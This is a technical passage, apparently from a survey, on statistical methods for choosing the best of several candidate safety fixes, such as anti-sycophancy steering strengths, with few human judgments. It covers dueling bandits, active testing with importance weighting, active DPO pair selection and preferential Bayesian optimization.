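The stopping rule mattered more than prices did. A simpler rule stops once the confidence interval for each of the leader's win probabilities lies above one half. It reduced the cost by 40% to 48% on three datasets and by 4% on the fourth. All these runs used a permitted error of one in ten billion, so the savings at δ = 0.05 could be quite different.

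A developer who pays $1 for each human comparison and a cent or less for each reply would save almost nothing by accounting for the price of replies. The method is more useful when some candidates' replies take judges much longer to read.

### When judges see no difference

Many methods count a tie as half a win for each side. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) notes that on average this is the same as tossing a coin to decide the winner. But recording ties separately preserves information that the noise from a coin toss would obscure.

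Suppose judges prefer fix A in 10% of comparisons, prefer fix B in 5%, and see no difference in the other 85%. If they have to choose and guess when unsure, A wins 52.5% of the time, and by Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,400 comparisons are enough to show that A is ahead. If they can declare ties, the developer can set those aside. A wins two thirds of the remaining comparisons, so 54 of them are enough, which takes about 360 comparisons in total.

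*Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences* (Bengs, Haddenhorst and Hüllermeier, 2023) uses the third answer, "no difference", in another way. A candidate scores one point for each opponent if the most common verdict is that the candidate is better, and half a point if the most common verdict is "no difference". The candidate with the most points is the Copeland winner.

The algorithm tracks each candidate's earned points and its possible points, which are the total it would have if it also beat every opponent it hasn't met. It takes the candidate with the most possible points and compares it with the unmet opponent that has the most earned points, repeating the comparison until one verdict is clearly the most common. The search ends when one candidate's earned points at least equal every rival's possible points. With 16 fixes, if one beats all 15 others, the search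 ends as soon as it has been compared with them, so the developer can skip the other 105 pairs.

If no candidate dominates, the developer may have to settle nearly every pair. Bengs and colleagues proved that any method needs on the order of K²·ln(1/δ)/Δ² comparisons in the worst case, where Δ is the smallest gap. Their algorithm comes within a logarithmic factor of this. A second version of the algorithm infers some wins from chains of other results, as SERPANT does, and settles at most K pairs, but its guarantee holds only if preferences, including ties, are transitive.

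In simulations on random sets of 20 candidates, with every win probability at least 0.1 away from one half and δ = 0.05, the first version needed an average of 3,621 comparisons and the second needed 1,854. Two older methods needed 26,641 and 34,449. No method made a mistake in 100 runs, even though the random preferences weren't necessarily transitive. The simulations didn't include ties, because no competing method could handle them.

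The most common verdict can hide the difference that matters for safety. In the example with 85% ties, the algorithm would record "no difference" after 14 comparisons if 12 were ties and each fix won one. Two fixes to the same model may well give equally good replies to most prompts and differ only on the few that tend to elicit flattery. A developer who cares about those prompts should analyze the verdicts that weren't ties or test those prompts separately.

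### When two candidates are equally good

As with numerical scores, a method that must find the single best candidate may run forever if two are exactly tied. Bengs and colleagues' algorithm may also run forever if a pair's two most common verdicts are equally common. An even split between the two fixes doesn't cause this problem if "no difference" is more common than either.

The usual solution is to accept any fix within a tolerance ε (epsilon) of the best. If ε is 0.05, the developer can compare two fixes 600 times and pick the one that wins more often. The chance of picking a fix whose true win rate is below 45% is at most 5%. For P and Q, this takes 600 comparisons instead of about 15,000.

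In a larger field, F could lose to G 52% of the time and G could lose to H 52% of the time, yet H could beat F by a wide margin. Methods that drop candidates after near ties therefore assume some order in the preferences. Under strong stochastic transitivity, if i beats j and j beats k, then i beats k by at least the larger of the two margins. Under the stochastic triangle inequality, i beats k by at most the sum of the two margins. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both conditions.

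With both assumptions, a knockout tournament described by Busa-Fekete and colleagues takes on the order of (K/ε²)·(1 + ln(1/δ)) comparisons to find a candidate within ε of the best. It pairs the candidates at random and keeps one from each pair, so half remain after each round. The triangle inequality ensures that small losses in successive rounds don't add up to more than ε. A developer looking for the Borda winner can use a tolerance without either assumption, and the number of comparisons still grows only in proportion to K.

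### What happens when the assumptions fail

| Method | Finds | What it assumes | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random opponents from the full list | Borda winner | no structure in the preferences | – |
| Saad and colleagues' algorithm | Condorcet winner | a Condorcet winner exists | it may name a candidate that loses to another |
| Cost-aware Track-and-Stop | Condorcet winner | a Condorcet winner exists | it may name the candidate with the least evidence against it |
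| Bengs and colleagues' first version | Copeland winner | one verdict is the most common for each pair | it may never stop |
| Bengs and colleagues' second version | Copeland winner | the same, plus transitive preferences | it may count victories that never happened |
| Knockout tournament | a candidate within ε of the best | strong transitivity and the triangle inequality | it may return a candidate that loses clearly to another |

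A developer who doubts that a Condorcet winner exists can require direct evidence that the chosen fix beats every rival. Saad and colleagues' second check and the simpler stopping rule in Gharat and colleagues' experiments both require this evidence. If there is no Condorcet winner, the chance that such a test will wrongly declare one is at most δ. Otherwise, it runs until the budget is used up.

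Strong transitivity simplifies the problem because every other candidate then has its highest loss rate against the winner. There is no better opponent to search for, and the older bound is the right one. But the observed win rates violated strong transitivity in all seven of Gharat and colleagues' datasets, and the triangle inequality failed even in the three without cycles. Some violations were small enough to be noise. In one image-generation dataset, the best model beat a second model 63% of the time and a third 60% of the time, although the second beat the third 52% of the time.

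The five fixes show how a larger violation can let the wrong fix win. They have a complete order, with P first, R second and Q third, but P beats Q by much less than strong transitivity requires. Suppose a knockout tournament with a tolerance of 0.05 pairs P with Q in the first round. Either may advance because they are nearly tied. If Q advances, it loses to R, and R can win the tournament even though judges prefer P to R 70% of the time.

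## Which prompts and outputs are worth a judgment?

On some prompts, a few judgments are enough to tell two fixes apart, while on others both fixes give almost the same reply. A developer who can guess which prompts are which may save judgments by choosing the first kind instead of drawing prompts at random.

Active learning picks the examples whose labels would most improve a model trained on them. Active testing, described in *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021), instead picks the examples whose labels would most improve a measurement of a finished model. Choosing among 16 finished fixes is a testing problem, while collecting preferences to train a new one is a learning problem.

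Training a model and measuring a fix can call for different examples. Suppose judges split evenly on whether a certain reply flatters the user. Another verdict on that reply teaches a model almost nothing, because the verdict is a coin toss. But the reply still counts toward the fix's average, and its verdicts are the noisiest, so they matter for measurement. Kossen and colleagues found that choosing examples by a popular active learning rule, which avoids those with irreducible noise, gave a less precise measurement of a model than a simple rule that favors any example on which the model is uncertain.

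### Why contested prompts alone mislead

Suppose fixes A and B give replies that look different on 25% of prompts, and judges prefer A's reply on 70% of those. On the other 75%, the replies look alike, but careful judges prefer B's 60% of the time. Over all prompts, A wins 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 47.5% of comparisons. A developer who judges only the prompts where the replies look different will measure a 70% win rate for A and choose the wrong fix, however many judgments they collect.

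Importance weighting corrects this bias as long as every prompt has some chance of selection. Let p(x) be the share of prompt x among the prompts the developer cares about, and q(x) the probability with which the developer picks it. Each verdict then counts p(x)/q(x) times. If π(x) is the win probability on prompt x, the expected weighted verdict is

Σₓ q(x)·(p(x)/q(x))·π(x) = Σₓ p(x)·π(x),

which is the true win rate whatever q is. No weight can make up for a prompt that the developer never picks.

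For example, suppose two prompts are equally common. A new fix beats the old one 90% of the time on the first and 60% on the second, so its true win rate is 75%. If the developer spends 80% of the judgments on the first prompt, the plain average tends to 84%. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the first prompt and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the second, so the weighted average tends to 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.6 = 75%.

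The correction makes the average noisier because each win on the second prompt now counts 2.5 times. One weighted verdict has a variance of 0.47, compared with 0.19 for a verdict on a randomly drawn prompt, so the developer needs 2.5 times as many judgments for the same precision. Even the best split, with 55% of judgments on the first prompt, reduces the number needed by only 4%.

### When uneven sampling pays

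The savings are larger when failures are concentrated in a small, recognizable group of prompts. Suppose a fix fails on 1% of everyday prompts and on 50% of provocative ones, which make up a tenth of the total. Its true failure rate is 5.9%. The number of weighted judgments the developer needs depends on how many of them go to provocative prompts:

| Share of judgments on provocative prompts | Judgments needed to match 100 random ones |
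|---|---|
| 10% (random sampling) | 100 |
| 44% | 40 |
| 85% | 100 |
| 95% | 295 |

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the best sampling probability is proportional to p(x)·√f(x), where f(x) is the chance of failure on prompt x. This puts 44% of the judgments on provocative prompts, as shown in the table. Kossen and colleagues recommend sampling in proportion to the expected loss, which here is f(x), though in practice they also give every example a minimum probability to limit the weights. Without that minimum, and with known failure rates and random verdicts, their rule would put 85% of the judgments on provocative prompts. It would save no judgments compared with random sampling, because each rare failure on an everyday prompt would count 5.9 times.

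The weights need an adjustment when the developer judges each prompt at most once, because the pool shrinks. For the m-th of M judgments from a pool of N prompts, Kossen and colleagues use the weight

v = 1 + ((N − M)/(N − m))·(1/((N − m + 1)·q) − 1).

Under random sampling, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. The weights also approach 1 as the developer judges more of the pool, because there is less left to correct for.

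Nobody knows the failure rates in advance, so a second model has to predict them. In tests on image classifiers, Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two simpler datasets and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 types of image. The predictions came from a separate group of models. When they used the uncertainty of the classifier under test, a small network trained on only 250 images, this method did worse than random sampling. If a model is overconfident, its worst mistakes have a low chance of being selected. A random forest, which needs less compute and makes different mistakes, gave the best results in that test. A developer should therefore be wary of asking a model to predict where it will be sycophantic.

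Predictions can also substitute for missing judgments. CELEUS, a method from Zhou and colleagues, evaluates one model by predicting a score for every unjudged example. It then uses weighted judgments to correct the predictions' average error. Because it uses an e-process, the interval stays valid whenever the developer stops. It reached the required precision with 54% to 62% fewer judged examples than competing methods. Human audits can similarly correct a model judge.

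### A new prompt or a second opinion?

A developer can also spend a judgment on an output that someone has already judged. Suppose the developer buys m judgments of each of n outputs, all from different prompts. Let s_b² be the variance in quality between outputs and s_w² the variance between judges of the same output. The average verdict then has variance

s_b²/n + s_w²/(nm).

If the total number of judgments, nm, is fixed, the second term is fixed too. The first term is smallest when n is as large as possible, so every judgment should go to a new prompt. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports this with experiments in which rating each document once produced more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

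The answer changes if outputs are expensive. Let a new output cost c_g and a judgment cost c_j, so that a budget C pays for n = C/(c_g + m·c_j) outputs. The variance becomes

(c_g + m·c_j)·(s_b² + s_w²/m)/C.

After multiplying this out, only two terms depend on m: m·c_j·s_b², which grows with m, and c_g·s_w²/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

m = √(s_w²·c_g/(s_b²·c_j)).

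If a chat reply costs 1 cent, a judgment costs $1 and the two variances are equal, m is 0.1, so one judgment per reply is best. But suppose the developer tests each fix in long agent runs that cost $9 each. Then m is 3. With a budget of $1,200 per fix, the options are:

| Judgments of each run | Runs that $1,200 buys | Cost of matching the best plan's precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | $1,500 |
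| 2 | 109 | $1,238 |
| 3 | 100 | $1,200 |
| 5 | 86 | $1,260 |
| 10 | 63 | $1,568 |

The exact number matters little, since using two to five judgments costs at most 5% more than the cheapest option. To estimate the two variances, the developer needs a small pilot study in which at least two people judge each output.

Giving all the fixes the same prompts makes repeated judgments of the same run more useful, because comparisons between fixes then contain less of the variation between outputs but just as much disagreement between judges. If shared prompts remove three quarters of s_b², the best number of judgments per run doubles to six.

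Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They simulated comparisons of two models against human ratings, using data modeled on collections of ratings for toxicity, chatbot safety and other qualities. For every collection, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to tell the models apart on at least one measure, and the design needing the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than collecting fewer for the same total budget. Accounting for each rater's habits across items can raise the best number of raters per item further. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), that number rose from 40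 to 100 for chatbot safety and from 9 to 20 for toxicity.

The studies disagree because they measure different things. Korn and Welty (2026) explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* that more items help when the goal is to match the majority's verdict, and more raters help when it is to capture the range of opinion. With one judgment per reply, we can't tell whether everyone rejects the same 15% of a fix's replies or 15% of people reject every reply. This distinction doesn't matter for ranking fixes by average verdict, but it does for finding replies that harm a minority.

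### Choosing prompts on which the likely winners differ

Active testing measures one model at a time, but a developer with many candidates only needs prompts that help to identify the best one. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, developed a method for this called Select-LLM. All candidates first answer every prompt in the pool, and a program scores how similar each pair of answers is. Each candidate starts with an equal probability of being the best. The method then repeats these steps:

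1. Pick the prompt with the lowest value of Σⱼ Σₖ Pⱼ·Pₖ·sⱼₖ, where Pⱼ is the current probability that candidate j is the best and sⱼₖ is the similarity between the answers of candidates j and k.
2. Obtain a correct reference answer to that prompt.
3. Multiply each candidate's probability by exp(s/τ), where s is the similarity of its answer to the reference and τ is a setting that controls how fast the probabilities change. Then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

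Suppose fixes A and B each have a 45% chance of being the best and C has 10%. On one prompt, A and C answer alike (similarity 0.9) and B answers differently from both (0.2). On another, A and B answer alike and C differs. The sums are 0.60 for the first prompt and 0.82 for the second, so the method picks the first, which separates A from B, over the second, which would only confirm that C is different.

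The 2026 revision of the paper tests Select-LLM on 23 datasets and 156 models. To identify the best model, Select-LLM needed 14.9% to 81.8% fewer reference answers than the strongest competing method. The reduction was smallest on Russian-English translation and largest on news summaries.

On six of the datasets, Select-LLM at first did worse than a simpler rule that picks the prompts with the least agreement, for up to 16% of the budget. Durmazkeser and colleagues explain that Select-LLM begins with unusually contentious prompts, so its early choices depend on how the best model happens to do on those. Its early mistakes can also be large. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, when Select-LLM found the best model in 70% of trials, its choice was at least 14.4% worse than the best model in one trial out of twenty. The corresponding figure for random sampling was 2.4%.

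Select-LLM compares candidates by their plain average on the chosen prompts. This average can be biased until the method has covered most of the pool. Importance weighting can't correct this bias because the rule always takes the prompt with the lowest sum, so every other prompt has a selection probability of zero at that step.

The experiments also needed fewer judgments than human evaluation would, because one reference answer could be used to score all the candidates. A person judging 16 different replies to a prompt about someone's business plan would have to give 16 verdicts. Durmazkeser and colleagues did not test human preferences or noisy judges, and they offer no guarantee for the selection rule.

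### Choosing prompts that settle a comparison sooner

*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, Google Research, 2026) presents a method for ranking models from human preferences that keeps an error guarantee. The method runs two e-processes for each pair of models. Each tracks the wealth of an imaginary bettor, one betting that the first model is better and the other that the second is. The method stops when either bettor's wealth reaches 1/α.

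Let ν be the estimated win rate of the model that is ahead, and π(x) the predicted chance that the second model wins on prompt x. To look for evidence that the second model is better, the method picks prompt x with a probability proportional to

p(x)·(ν/(1 − ν))^π(x),

which favors prompts where that model should win. To look for evidence for the first model, it turns the fraction upside down. It mixes the two rules in proportion to the wealth of the two bettors, then adds a share of ordinary random prompts so that none has zero probability. After each verdict, it multiplies each bettor's wealth by p(x)/q(x) as well as by the usual factor, which is 2ν for a win and 2(1 − ν) for a loss.

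The two prompts with win probabilities of 90% and 60% show how much this can save. With ν = 0.75, the expected numbers of judgments needed to reach a wealth of 20 are approximately:

| Share of judgments on the first prompt | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 50% (random sampling) | 23 |
| 58% (the best share) | 21 |
| 80% | 81 |
| 20% | may never reach 20 |

Poor predictions of π(x) can therefore waste many judgments, but the test remains valid. q(x) cancels when averaged over the choice of prompt, as it does in a weighted average. If the second model wins no more than half of all comparisons on the target prompts, the expected factor for its bettor is at most 1, whatever the predictions were. The chance of naming the worse model is then at most α. This guarantee requires the developer to record the actual probability of choosing each prompt. If the models might be exactly tied, the threshold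 must be 2/α to limit the chance of declaring any winner to α.

In the experiments, a language model predicted people's preferences from the text of the prompt and earlier results, without seeing the replies. Using these predictions to choose prompts required fewer judgments than random sampling in 57% to 59% of trials, depending on the dataset. The 57% figure, for LMArena votes, has a standard error of 7 points, so the advantage there could be due to chance.

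Other selection rules did worse than random sampling on all three datasets. Picking the prompts where the preference was hardest to predict, a rule borrowed from active testing, beat random sampling in only 12% to 38% of trials. Picking prompts with the most dissimilar replies did so in 41% to 44%, which suggests that Select-LLM's idea may not work for human judgments. When a program scores answers by their similarity to a reference, different wording leads to different scores, but people may like two very different replies equally well.

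To rank many models, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use the pairwise test inside a standard sorting algorithm, which orders a list by comparing two items at a time. They also allow a higher error rate for comparisons that look expensive to settle. With a version based on quicksort, they obtained these results:

| Dataset | Models | Judgments used | Judgments used with equal error rates | Agreement with human choices | Agreement of a Bradley-Terry ranking from all judgments |
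|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 46 | 9.7% | 15.0% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 19 | 21.8% | 29.7% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% | 11.5% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Using 7% to 22% of the judgments thus produced a ranking nearly as good as using all of them. Most of the saving probably comes from skipping pairs and stopping early, because choosing prompts made little difference to single comparisons. The uneven error limits suit ranking a whole list better than finding a winner. Near ties take many judgments to settle, so a comparison between two closely matched leaders would get one of the loosest limits.

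### Choosing judgments to train on

If none of the 16 fixes is good enough, the developer may want to use judgments to train a better one. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Two studies from spring 2026 tested whether actively choosing the pairs improves the result and reached different conclusions.

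| | Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback* | Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat* |
|---|---|---|
| Where the replies come from | 30 models from 12 families | the model in training |
| How the active rules choose | one pair per prompt, with a large predicted difference in quality | uncertain prompts first, then pairs with a large predicted difference |
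| Who judges | a large language model | reward models or GPT-5 models |
| Model in training | 8 billion parameters | up to 7 billion parameters |
| Main measures | gains on four benchmarks | win rate against the starting model, and change in general ability |

Melikidze and colleagues found large gains from choosing which pairs of replies to judge. A small group of neural networks predicted the quality of each reply and the uncertainty of each prediction. One of their two new rules pairs a reply that may be the best with one that may be the worst, and the other picks the pair with the largest plausible difference in quality. These rules raised the average benchmark score by 0.127 and 0.120, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the new rules did better than models trained on 60,000 random pairs.

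Three rules from the literature on dueling bandits gained only 0.016 to 0.023, less than choosing pairs at random did. Two of them tended to pair strong replies with each other. This makes sense when searching for the best reply, but it leaves little contrast to learn from.

A rule that needs no judgments did best on these benchmarks, with a gain of 0.137. It always treats the reply of a 32-billion-parameter model as better than that of a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from contrast between good and bad replies, which a developer can sometimes get without judgments. But when the pairs were used to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts human preferences, the rule gained only 0.100, compared with 0.278 for random pairs.

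Oh and colleagues found little benefit from active selection. With GPT-5 as the judge and general instructions as prompts, the model trained on random pairs won 54.7% of comparisons with its starting version, and the model trained on actively chosen pairs won 49.0%. On harmlessness, with GPT-5-mini judging a smaller model, the figures were 85.1% and 66.4%. Each cycle of selection and training took 20.2 times as long with active selection as with random pairs.

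Active selection did help in some settings where training was unstable. When a 2-billion-parameter model was trained for harmlessness using a safety reward model, training on random pairs lowered its general ability by an average of 9.6 percentage points, while active selection left it unchanged. The three random runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.9 points. In other settings, both methods damaged the model about equally.

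The studies likely reached different conclusions in part because they used different pools of replies. Replies from 30 models of very different sizes vary widely in quality, so a good rule can find pairs with a strong contrast. When several replies come from one model, they are more alike, and a random pair may be nearly as useful as a chosen one. But the studies also differ in their judges, measures and selection rules, and Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, so the cause remains uncertain.

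There is also a theoretical argument against judging pairs that differ greatly in quality. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) presents a method for correctly predicting the preferred reply in every pair on a fixed list. If a confidence interval for the difference in quality lies entirely above zero, the better reply is clear, even if the interval is wide. A judgment is more useful on a pair whose interval includes zero, even if that interval is narrower. The method therefore concentrates on near ties, and the paper proves that the number of judgments it needs depends on how close in quality the replies in each pair are. The proof assumes that differences in quality depend linearly on known features of the replies.

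The two approaches have different aims. DPO needs clear examples of better and worse replies, while Zhao and Jun want a reward model that orders even similar replies correctly. But this difference doesn't fully explain the results for reward models in Melikidze and colleagues' study. Pairs with large predicted differences improved those models by 0.312 and 0.339, compared with 0.278 for random pairs. The most uncertain pairs improved them by 0.297, which is within the study's margin of noise of the result for random pairs.

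## When can judgments of one candidate inform the choice of another?

Elimination rules treat candidates as unrelated, so even 100 judgments of one don't improve their estimates of the other 15. But many candidates are different settings of the same intervention. A developer may vary how strongly a steering vector shifts the model's activations, what share of the training data consists of honest corrections, or how heavily training penalizes flattery. If a steering strength of 7 works well, a strength of 8 probably works about as well, so a judgment of one is evidence about the other.

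Bayesian optimization methods use such evidence to find the best setting of something that is slow or expensive to test. They fit a statistical model of quality across all the settings and use it to choose which to test next.

### Estimating sixteen settings from three

Suppose the developer's 16 fixes are strengths 0 to 15 of one steering vector, where 0 leaves the model unchanged. The usual statistical model is a Gaussian process, a prior over whole curves in which the qualities at any group of settings are jointly normal. The developer specifies the average, here a 60% pass rate, and a kernel, which gives the covariance between any two settings:

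k(x, x′) = 0.1² · exp(−(x − x′)²/(2 · 3²)).

The 0.1 means that pass rates typically lie within about 10 percentage points of the average. The 3 is the length scale, which sets how quickly quality can change with strength. With these values, the correlation in quality is 0.95 between neighboring strengths, 0.25 between strengths five apart, and almost zero between strengths ten apart.

The developer now buys 100 judgments at each of strengths 2, 7 and 12, and the pass rates are 50%, 70% and 64%. The posterior for any strength x is again normal, with

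average = m + k(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹(y − m),

variance = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k(x).

Here y holds the three pass rates, m is the prior average, s² is the variance of the error in each pass rate (0.05²), K holds the covariances among the three judged strengths, and k(x) holds their covariances with x. The estimate is the prior average plus a weighted sum of the surprises. For strength 8 it is

60 + 0.73 × 10 + 0.18 × 4 − 0.04 × (−10) = 68.4%.

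This is the highest estimate, although nobody has judged strength 8. Its standard deviation is 4.9 points, about the same as the standard error from 100 direct judgments.

### Where to judge next

An acquisition rule turns the posterior into a choice of the next setting. Three rules are common:

- Upper confidence bound picks the setting with the highest optimistic score, here the estimate plus two standard deviations.
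- Expected improvement picks the setting whose true quality is expected to exceed the best estimate among the judged settings by the most, counting any shortfall as zero.
- The knowledge gradient picks the setting where a new batch of judgments would, on average, most raise the highest estimate on the whole curve.

For another batch of 100 judgments, the rules give these values, in percentage points:

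| Strength | Observed | Estimate | Standard deviation | Optimistic score | Expected improvement | Knowledge gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 52.5 | 4.4 | 61.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7 | 70 | 67.6 | 4.4 | 76.4 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| 8 | – | 68.4 | 4.9 | 78.2 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| 9 | – | 67.9 | 5.6 | 79.2 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | – | 66.6 | 5.6 | 77.9 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 64 | 63.7 | 4.4 | 72.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
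| 15 | – | 61.1 | 8.4 | 77.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The first two rules choose strength 9, though expected improvement does so only narrowly. The knowledge gradient chooses 15 because a batch there has about an 18% chance of revealing a clearly different and better setting, while a batch at 9 would mostly move the choice between neighbors of nearly equal quality.

These estimates depend on the length scale. If it were 1 instead of 3, the estimate for strength 8 would be 64.9% with a standard deviation of 8.4 points, and the three batches would provide little information about most other strengths. Software usually estimates the length scale from the data, but three points are too few to do this reliably. A smooth curve is also the wrong model for an intervention that works up to some strength and then suddenly makes the text incoherent.

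### When judges only compare settings

In preferential Bayesian optimization, the Gaussian process describes the latent utility f behind judges' choices between the outputs of two settings. The link function in the Bradley-Terry model is logistic. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, use the similar probit link, the cumulative normal curve Φ:

P(x₁ beats x₂) = Φ((f(x₁) − f(x₂))/σ),

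where σ sets how noisy the judgments are.

The formulas for the posterior no longer apply, because a win for x₁ makes the bell curve for f(x₁) − f(x₂) lopsided. Large negative values become much less plausible, but the plausibility of large positive ones barely changes. Software therefore approximates the posterior with a normal distribution, for example one centered on the true posterior's peak.

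Starting from such an approximation, Wu and Gardner found an exact formula for the effect of one more comparison. Let D = f(x₁) − f(x₂) and σ = 1. If x₁ wins, the expected utility of any setting x changes by

(φ(τ)/Φ(τ)) · Cov(f(x), D)/√(Var(D) + 1), where τ = E(D)/√(Var(D) + 1)

and φ is the height of the normal curve. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have independent utilities with variance 1 and equal averages. A win raises the expected utility of x₁ by 0.46 and lowers that of x₂ by as much. A third setting that resembles x₁ more than x₂ also rises. But if x₁ was already 3 units ahead, its expected win adds only 0.05. An upset would lower its expected utility by 1.23, but has only a 4% chance of happening.

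The exact knowledge gradient chooses the next pair by computing the highest expected utility on the curve after each of the two possible verdicts and weighting each value by the probability of that verdict. An earlier rule, EUBO, picks the pair with the highest expected utility for the better of the two settings, which is equivalent to assuming that the next judgment will contain no error.

Wu and Gardner compared the rules on six standard test functions with two to seven parameters. Each run used 108 to 128 simulated comparisons, and they averaged the results over 20 runs. They set the noise so that comparisons among the top 1% of settings came out wrong 10% of the time. At that error rate, the exact rule did better than EUBO, random pairs and a version of expected improvement on every function but one. It also beat nearly all of them when the error rate was 30%. Expected improvement was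 competitive even though it was designed for numerical scores.

EUBO did slightly better in a case study with error-free comparisons, ending 0.0182 below the best utility, while the exact rule ended 0.0191 below. The exact rule still assumed noisy judgments (σ = 1), so it avoided comparing similar settings, even though the simulated judge would have ordered them perfectly. A developer who overestimates the judges' noise may make a slightly worse choice for the same reason.

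### When there are many parameters

Sixteen strengths lie on one line, but a data mixture with 30 sources has 29 proportions to choose. Searching that whole space takes too many judgments. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) presents methods that instead search near the best setting found so far. One of them, TuRPBO, looks for challengers inside a region around that setting. It enlarges the region after challengers win several times in a row and shrinks it after several failures. Two others, PrefSQP and GIPBO, use nearby comparisons to estimate which direction of change would improve the setting. GIPBOr is a faster version of GIPBO that picks the nearby settings at random.

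They tested the methods on controllers for two simulated walking robots. Each search started from the best of several random controllers and then tried 330 more for the robot with 33 parameters, or 1,020 for the robot with 102. These are the average returns of the best controllers over ten runs:

| Method | 33 parameters | 102 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| TuRPBO (local) | 768 | 275 |
| GIPBOr (local) | 453 | 267 |
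| PrefSQP (local) | 427 | 202 |
| qEUBO, a form of EUBO (global) | 629 | 122 |
| GLISp (global) | 630 | 112 |
| Random search | 360 | 113 |

With 102 parameters, all the local methods did much better than the global ones. With 33 parameters, results varied so much between runs that TuRPBO's lead over the global methods could be due to chance. The local methods also had far higher total returns over the search, but this matters little to a developer who cares only about the final choice.

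A good starting point is essential. When the search began from two random controllers, the gradient-based methods did worse than random search, and TuRPBO with 33 parameters finished no better than random search. Global methods were also competitive on smooth problems with few parameters.

Another option is to reduce the number of parameters first. *BOReFT* (Agarwal, Angell and colleagues, 2026) does this for steering. It trains a small set of numbers that control a shift in a frozen language model's activations, then uses expected improvement to search over those numbers. The method found more hidden words in a word-guessing game than strong language-model baselines did, and better molecules on two of three objectives. The total loss has two parts: the gap between the best possible output and the best output the learned space can produce, and the gap between that output and the one the search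 finds. More judgments reduce only the second gap. A developer who varies the strength of a poorly chosen steering vector faces the same limit.

BOReFT is the closest of these experiments to a safety intervention, but a program scored its outputs. None of the experiments tuned a safety fix on live human judgments, so it is unknown how many fewer judgments a developer would need.

### How the number of comparisons grows

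Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, compare three bounds on cumulative regret after T comparisons. Regret here is how far the best setting's win probability against each chosen setting exceeds one half, averaged over the two settings in a pair. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are:

| Algorithm | Bound | Parameters at which the bound becomes useless |
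|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB (2024) | Γκ²√T | 5 |
| POP-BO (2024) | (ΓT)^(3/4) | 3 |
| MR-LPF (2025) | √(ΓT) | none |

Γ is the maximum information gain, the most that T well-chosen observations could reveal about the utility curve:

Γ = max ½ ln det(I + K/λ),

where K holds the covariances among the observations and λ plays the role of noise. Take 100 numerical judgments with λ = 1. If every setting had the same quality, Γ would be 2.3, because the later judgments would mostly repeat the earlier ones. If each judgment concerned a different, unrelated setting, Γ would be 34.7. A smaller Γ means that settings share more information, so the search needs fewer judgments.

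For the squared exponential kernel, Γ grows only as a power of ln T. For the rougher Matérn kernels, it grows as T^(d/(2ν+d)), where d is the number of parameters and ν measures smoothness. The last column of the table uses ν = 2.5, the value in Wu and Gardner's experiments. For the values in the table, the older bounds grow at least in proportion to T, so they don't guarantee that the search improves.

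With a Matérn kernel, MR-LPF needs on the order of 1/ε^(2+d/ν) comparisons to choose a setting within ε of the best. Halving ε takes about 5 times as many comparisons with one parameter and 64 times as many with ten. Kayal and colleagues point out that these orders match the known ones for numerical scores, so using comparisons instead of scores raises the number needed only by a constant factor, though that factor may be large.

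### Why lopsided comparisons reveal so little

The constant κ in the MaxMinLCB bound measures how flat the link function can get. It is the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) over all pairs, where p is the win probability. With a logistic link and a largest utility difference of R, κ = exp(R) + 2 + exp(−R), so it grows almost exponentially with the range:

| Largest difference in utility | Best setting's win rate against the worst | κ |
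|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5 |
| 2 | 88% | 10 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 |

In 1,000 comparisons, a setting that trails by 5 units wins about 7 times and one that trails by 6 wins about 2 or 3 times. The judgments clearly show that both are worse, but give little information about how much worse. By contrast, going from a tie to 1 unit behind lowers the expected number of wins from 500 to 269.

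MR-LPF avoids this problem by gradually narrowing its comparisons to closely matched settings. It works in rounds, so 1,600 comparisons would be split into rounds of 40, 253, 637 and 670. Within a round, it picks the pair of remaining settings whose difference in utility is most uncertain. At the end of each round, it drops every setting that clearly loses to another. Once all the remaining win probabilities lie between 25% and 75%, 1/(p(1 − p)) is below 6 and replaces κ in the bound.

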